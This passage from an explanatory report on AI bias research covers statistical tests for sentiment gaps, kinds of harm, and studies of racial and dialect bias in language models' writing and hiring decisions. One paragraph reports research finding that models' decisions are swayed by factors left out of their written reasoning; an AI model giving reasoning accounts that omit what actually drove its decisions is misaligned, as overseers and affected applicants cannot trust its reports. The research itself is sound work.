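The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For the 144 changes in gap in the persona study, the threshold would be about 0.00035. The study's 2,000 bootstrap samples are too few to apply that threshold, because 0.00035 of 2,000 is less than one sample.

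AlDahoul and colleagues had 368 usable estimates for race, gender and age, and 281 were significant before correction. Chance alone would give about 18. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/368. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as significant, and so does every smaller one. After this correction, 276 of the 281 results remained significant.

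The racial comparisons also used the stricter Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding. It starts from the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes it slightly after each significant result, stopping at the first nonsignificant one. Most of the differences between Black and White personas passed this test, which is much stronger evidence than a few unadjusted intervals that exclude zero.

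### Showing that a gap is small

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two groups are treated equally, because a study may have too few texts to detect a difference. AlDahoul and colleagues note that showing parity would require "an equivalence test with a prespecified margin". Researchers first choose the largest gap they would consider too small to matter, then count the groups as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin on either side of zero. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

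Here is how the Qwen gaps would fare with a margin of 0.05, chosen only for illustration.

| Compared with European American | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.012 to 0.048 | Yes | Yes |
| Hispanic and Latino American | -0.026 to 0.106 | No | No |
| Asian American | 0.076 to 0.124 | Yes | No |

The African American result is both significantly different from zero and equivalent within the margin, which is possible because a gap can be real and still be smaller than the size that matters. But the result only narrowly passes the equivalence test, and rounding in the published averages or a margin of 0.04 could change it. Researchers need to set the margin before they see the data so that they can't choose one that gives the answer they want.

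For Hispanic and Latino Americans, the equivalence test is inconclusive, and with only 103 prompts it could not have shown equivalence. The 90% interval extends about 0.066 on either side of the measured gap, so even a measured gap of zero would fail the test. With 50 texts per group and a standard deviation of 0.33, as in the persona study, the interval would extend about 0.11 on either side, so a study of that size can detect a large racial gap but can't show that a model's gap is small.

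## Whether small gaps amount to harm

Setting the margin for an equivalence test requires a judgement about harm, because the margin can't be derived statistically. A researcher who chooses 0.05 should be able to say who would be worse off if the gap were 0.10 instead.

### Two kinds of harm

A system causes allocational harm when it distributes jobs, loans, housing or services unfairly between groups. It causes representational harm when it portrays a group in a demeaning or distorted way, or leaves the group out. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists stereotyping, under-representation and denigration among the forms of representational harm. *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (2022) adds affective harm, in which a group is tied to a particular emotion, as in the stereotype of the angry Black woman.

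When a language model continues a Wikipedia sentence about a boxer, the resulting text does not determine whether anyone gets a job or a loan. Any harm from the gaps found with BOLD is therefore representational, unless someone later uses such text in a decision.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Another 23 had a vague motive or none. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also ask them to treat representational harm as bad in itself, instead of justifying a measure of stereotypes by unmeasured effects on hiring.

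They give an example of such a statement, about toxicity scorers that rate African American English as more offensive than other English. Platforms that use these scorers may remove more posts by its speakers, who then have to change how they write or lose their audience. The scores also reinforce the belief that the dialect is bad English, which has long led employers, landlords and courts to treat its speakers worse.

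Papers that report sentiment gaps rarely explain how the gap harms anyone. In *BOLD*, for example, the share of negative texts was 0.67 percentage points higher for African Americans than for European Americans. A text that invents an arrest could harm the person it describes, but that harm would be just as bad if there were no gap. Black readers could feel demeaned, or other readers could come to think worse of Black people. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The percentages don't support any of them, because the negative texts may include sympathetic accounts of injustice as well as insults.

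Regard comes closer to showing harm, since an unfavourable portrayal is by definition a representational harm. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* also proposes that fear, anger or confidence in a chatbot's reply may change how a user interprets the same facts. But the study measured only the models' ratings, not any effect on readers.

Blodgett and colleagues' approach also implies that the direction of a gap matters. They argue that some language does harm by helping to keep a social hierarchy in place. By that standard, a gap of 0.03 against African Americans is worse than the gap of 0.03 against European Americans in the Qwen results. Someone who thinks everyone is entitled to the same treatment, whatever their group's history, would count the two equally. Measurement can't settle this disagreement, so researchers should report the direction of a gap and state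 which view they take.

A difference is not automatically a defect. *AI biases as asymmetries*, a review of bias in AI systems, points out that language models can write sentences only because they learn which words occur together more often than others.

### Reasons to worry about a small gap

A small gap can add up because a popular model writes so much text. If the difference in *BOLD* is real, a million texts about each group would include about 6,700 additional negative texts about African Americans. Human writers have different prejudices, some of which cancel out across a newspaper or a library, but a single model repeats the same tendency for millions of users.

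The best reply is that no one reads a million texts. Someone who read ten texts a day about European Americans would see about 270 negative ones in a year, and someone who read ten a day about African Americans would see about 24 more. It isn't obvious that 24 more mildly negative texts would change anyone's opinion. The total matters more if small effects on many readers add up to a change in what a society believes, but counting texts can't show whether they do.

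Rare, very hostile texts are another concern, since one may do more damage than a thousand slightly gloomy ones. But they hardly change the average sentiment, which is a reason to count them directly.

The clearest case of harm from a small gap is a decision with a cut-off, where a small shift in scores changes the outcome for some people. Suppose a lender has a model summarise each applicant's file, and sends the application to a stricter review if the summary's sentiment score is below a cut-off. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, but the average is 0.20 for group A and 0.17 for group B. The table shows how many of 100,000 applicants from each group would fall below each of three cut-offs.

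| Cut-off | Group A | Group B | Extra people in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50,000 | 52,989 | 2,989 | 1.06 |
| -0.30 | 10,565 | 12,000 | 1,435 | 1.14 |
| -0.80 | 621 | 765 | 144 | 1.23 |

A cut-off near the average affects the most people, while an extreme one produces the largest relative difference. At a cut-off of -0.30, 1,435 people in group B get the stricter review but would have avoided it if their group had the same average as group A, and none of them could tell this from their own summary.

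A gap in tone could affect people even if a lender made tone only a small part of its decision. If tone were one of ten independent, equally variable and equally weighted parts of a score, and the lender reviewed the same share of group A as at -0.30, the number of extra people reviewed in group B would fall from 1,435 to about 440. Those 440 people would still face a stricter review because of how a model writes. Such uses are plausible. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) note in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that personnel selection already includes automated analysis of applicants' social-media posts.

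### Reasons to think a small gap may be harmless

Accurate writing about slavery or discrimination has a negative tone. A biography of a child who desegregated a school has to mention the mob outside it. If such events appear more often in biographies of African Americans, an honest writer would also produce a sentiment gap, and removing that gap would leave readers worse off.

This defence works for that child's biography but not for a dentist's. A model that brought hardship into every text about a Black person would distort by portraying Black people only as victims, even if each sentence were sympathetic. Prompts unrelated to race can separate the two explanations. When AlDahoul and colleagues removed the headlines about race, immigration and policing, the disparity between Black and White personas remained.

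A related worry is that equalising the averages would erase history, since the easiest way to make the child's biography more positive is to leave out the mob. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, add that a model with no racial associations might fail at useful tasks such as recognising a stereotype. A developer can avoid both problems by requiring equal tone only on matched prompts, such as requests for a cover letter.

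Readers may also fail to notice a small difference. Anyone who read a handful of the Qwen model's texts about African and European Americans would not notice the gap.

*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) points out, though, that people can suffer a harm without noticing it. The loan applicants above never see how the model wrote about anyone else. The objection is stronger for harms that depend on changing a reader's mind, but it still needs testing, because people can pick up an association without noticing. Shieh and colleagues warn of lower self-esteem and worse performance at school among people who encounter stereotypes, but they take those effects from earlier psychological research and did not show their stories to readers.

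Readers notice some differences in how models treat people. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fleisig and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text by native speakers of ten varieties of English. Native speakers rated the replies to less prestigious varieties as more stereotyping and more condescending than the replies to standard ones. Stereotyping was 18 percentage points higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 understood the varieties better. A sentiment score could easily miss these problems, because a condescending reply can also be cheerful.

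Another objection is that positive stereotypes can raise sentiment scores. A model that describes every Asian American as hardworking and gifted at mathematics will get high scores even though the portrayal is distorted. A favourable gap, or no gap, therefore does not prove that a group is safe from representational harm.

A story can cast a character in a weaker role and still have a warm tone. Some of Shieh and colleagues' prompts asked language models for one character with more power and one with less, such as a star student who mentors a struggling classmate. The researchers divided each group's share of the less powerful characters by its share of the more powerful ones. In stories about work, the median ratio for Asian women across five models was 3.75, so they were far more common in the weaker role. In stories about school it was 0.45, which fits the stereotype of Asian students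 as high achievers.

A sentiment score is easy to compute and picks up open hostility, but like any single score, it can't detect every harm. Developers have already trained recent models to avoid open hostility. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found in seven models that safety training blocked negative stereotypes while still allowing positive ones about privileged groups. A test that mainly detects unpleasant language will miss more and more of the remaining bias as models' language becomes more polite.

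### Whether benchmark scores predict realistic behaviour

A bias score could be useful as a warning even if the gap it measures harms nobody, but only if models with worse scores also behave worse in ordinary use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Bias in Language Models*, using stereotypes about gender and occupation.

One study gave seven chat models three short tests adapted from existing benchmarks. One test has the model identify whom "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary, and compares its accuracy when the answer fits the stereotype with its accuracy when it doesn't. The study then had the same models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and reading exercises for people learning English.

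The short tests didn't predict bias in the longer texts. The model that was least biased on a short test was also least biased on a realistic task only as often as expected by chance, one time in seven. Bias on each of the three realistic tasks was also largely uncorrelated with bias on the others, so a model could write balanced bedtime stories but unbalanced user profiles.

With only seven models, a correlation has to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship can't be ruled out. Lum and colleagues also didn't test race or sentiment. But people rarely use chatbots to finish sentence fragments from Wikipedia, so there is little reason to expect BOLD's scores to predict behaviour elsewhere any better.

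### Praise for African Americans, harsh judgements of their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues found a much sharper mismatch. They gave language models the same message in African American English and in standard English, for example "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The prompts asked what the writer tends to be like, without mentioning race, and the researchers compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They got similar results with unrelated tweets in each dialect.

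When the researchers named African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were all positive, including "brilliant". When they used only the dialect, the top adjectives were all negative. Across the study's 12 models, the associations with the dialect were less favourable than any stereotype of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since 1933.

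Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions about the writers.

| Decision | African American English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death for murder, instead of life in prison | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. These decisions are artificial, since no court would convict someone based on one unrelated tweet, but they show that a model can pass a test that names a group and still treat its members worse. The same models would have appeared favourable to African Americans on a sentiment benchmark that used racial labels.

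The result also matters for debiasing, because training on human feedback improved the portrayal of African Americans mainly when the prompt named them. GPT-3.5 had this training, unlike its predecessor GPT-3. On a scale from -2 to +2, the average favourability of the adjectives linked to the named group rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while that of adjectives linked to the dialect rose only from -1.15 to -1.03. Larger models were likewise less prejudiced when the prompt named the group, but more prejudiced against the dialect.

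One alternative explanation is that models respond negatively to any nonstandard text. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against deviations from standard English could account for the results.

Abdullah and Orji's September 2026 follow-up suggests a smaller effect and makes the alternative harder to dismiss. They tested ten open-weight models on 260 messages, each in four versions, with prompts about choosing a tenant, accepting a neighbour or picking a roommate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard English (effect size 0.18). In the tenant prompts, negative adjectives were only about 3% more probable, but positive ones were about 20% less probable.

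As a check, the researchers replaced the dialect difference with a trivial one, such as liking red or liking blue, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger than the effects of these trivial differences. In the roommate prompts, both "dirty" and "clean" were more probable after African American English. A model with a clear stereotype would make one more probable and the other less probable, so part of the effect may be a reaction to unfamiliar text.

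The models did have difficulty predicting the dialect, and across the four varieties, this difficulty had a correlation of 0.92 with the average shift towards negative adjectives. The correlation is not statistically significant, because with only four points it would have to exceed 0.95. The results for the two Nigerian varieties are more informative. Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative adjectives, while standard Nigerian English lowered it. The models therefore can't have been reacting only to signs that the writer was Nigerian, and the prestige or familiarity of the variety must have mattered too.

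African American English had more negative associations in all ten models for roommates and in nine of ten for neighbours. But Abdullah and Orji measured word probabilities and didn't ask the models to accept or reject anyone. Their Nigerian sentences also came from a language model, though two native speakers checked them.

### Hidden associations in a model that looks fair on BOLD

In December 2023, Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4 on BOLD's prompts and on a separate set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people. These are the results for race from their supplement.

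| Group | Average sentiment on BOLD | "Yes" decisions, race stated | "Yes" decisions, race implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.244 | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| European American | 0.247 | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| Hispanic and Latino American | 0.289 | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| Asian American | 0.324 | 89.7% | 89.2% |

They conclude that GPT-4 shows little or no bias on these tests. That is reasonable for African and European Americans, whose averages differ by only 0.003. But the average pairwise gap across the four groups is 0.047, almost the same as the 0.052 for the biased Qwen model that *MASCRDM* set out to fix. Without an agreed margin for acceptable gaps, two teams can reach opposite conclusions from nearly identical results.

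Next, Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write "black" or "white" next to each word on a list. It put "white" next to all eight positive words, such as "marvelous" and "joyful", and "black" next to all eight negative ones, such as "horrible" and "nasty". They scored such answers with

score = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) - 1

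which gives 1 + 1 - 1 = 1 here, the maximum. If five of each group's eight words had fitted, the score would have been 0.25. *The Illusion of Debiasing* used the same kind of forced choice, with similar results.

To test whether the associations affect decisions, researchers had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. It recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job more often. Across eight models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, the test statistic implies that roughly 61% of decisions went against the disadvantaged group, compared with 50% if decisions were balanced.

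The two tests were related. In GPT-4, each one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, enough to move a 50% chance to 73%. This is better evidence of a link to decisions than there is for sentiment scores, but the researchers put both tasks into a single prompt, so the model's word list was already in its context when it decided. The decisions also involved the same ideas as the lists. For example, one was about who should draw "painful" and who should draw "joyful" in a children's art competition.

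The bias was weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. Its average yes score when asked whether someone should get an unfavourable option was 0.85 for members of disadvantaged groups and 0.59 for others. For favourable options, the scores were 0.97 and 0.93. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reports that direct comparison also strengthens dialect bias. BOLD scores one text about one person, so it can't detect a bias that appears only when a model has to choose between two people, as employers and landlords often do.

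Newer models still behave differently on direct and indirect tests. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, the seven models tested tended to go against stereotypes when the question was explicit and to reproduce them when it was indirect. In the paper's example about caste, a model refuses to choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar to lead a temple committee, but fills in a blank with "Brahmin". The study counts continuing a text as an indirect task, which suggests that free continuations can still reveal stereotypes that direct questions do not.

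### Names on job applications

Audits that change only a person's name come closest to real allocational decisions, and their results have varied with how much realistic detail they include. According to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues found no significant differences in how GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 treated résumés that differed only in race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups when the tests added company names, descriptions of workplace culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates.

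Instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, failed in these settings. Removing the directions in the models' activations that correlated with race and gender reduced the bias in every scenario Karvonen and Marks tried. The demand for the top 10% is also a strict cut-off, which magnifies a small shift, but they changed several other details of the context too, so the cut-off may not be the main cause.

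Some of these gaps favour minorities. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for influences on decisions that models leave out of their written reasoning. In hiring, Black-sounding names had an effect in five of seven models, and some of the racial effects favoured candidates the model perceived as minorities. The paper describes its race and gender findings as consistent with Karvonen and Marks's. A Black applicant might therefore be helped by their name but hurt by a sentence in African American English, and neither effect would show up in the tone of a biography.

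The direction of the gap is even less predictable when the name belongs to a chatbot's user instead of a job candidate. In Tonneau and colleagues' requests for advice, racial gaps often reversed when the prompt signalled race by something other than a name, so an audit that uses only names can't establish how a model treats a racial group.

### Hispanic and Latino people

GPT-4's tone on BOLD was slightly more positive for Hispanic and Latino Americans (0.289) than for European Americans (0.247), although with 103 prompts that difference is only about one standard error. In the paired hiring test, the same model recommended candidates with Hispanic names for lower-status jobs more often than candidates with White names. Someone relying on the sentiment scores would have expected Hispanic candidates to have no disadvantage, or a small advantage.

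The word lists were not a reliable warning sign either. In Bai and colleagues' pilot, GPT-4 scored 0.89 for linking Hispanic names with negative words, but in the larger replication a few months later it scored about zero, as it did with two other wordings of the prompt. The score for the words "black" and "white" was close to 1 every time, so the instability seems to be specific to names.

Other results depend on which cue signals a person's group. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the model QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who could speak Spanish, a skill that many Hispanic applicants have but that doesn't make someone Hispanic. Sentiment scores also don't measure how often a group is left out of stories. In Shieh and colleagues' stories, Latino characters were usually the most common after White ones, but never made up more than 13.2% of the characters for any model and topic.
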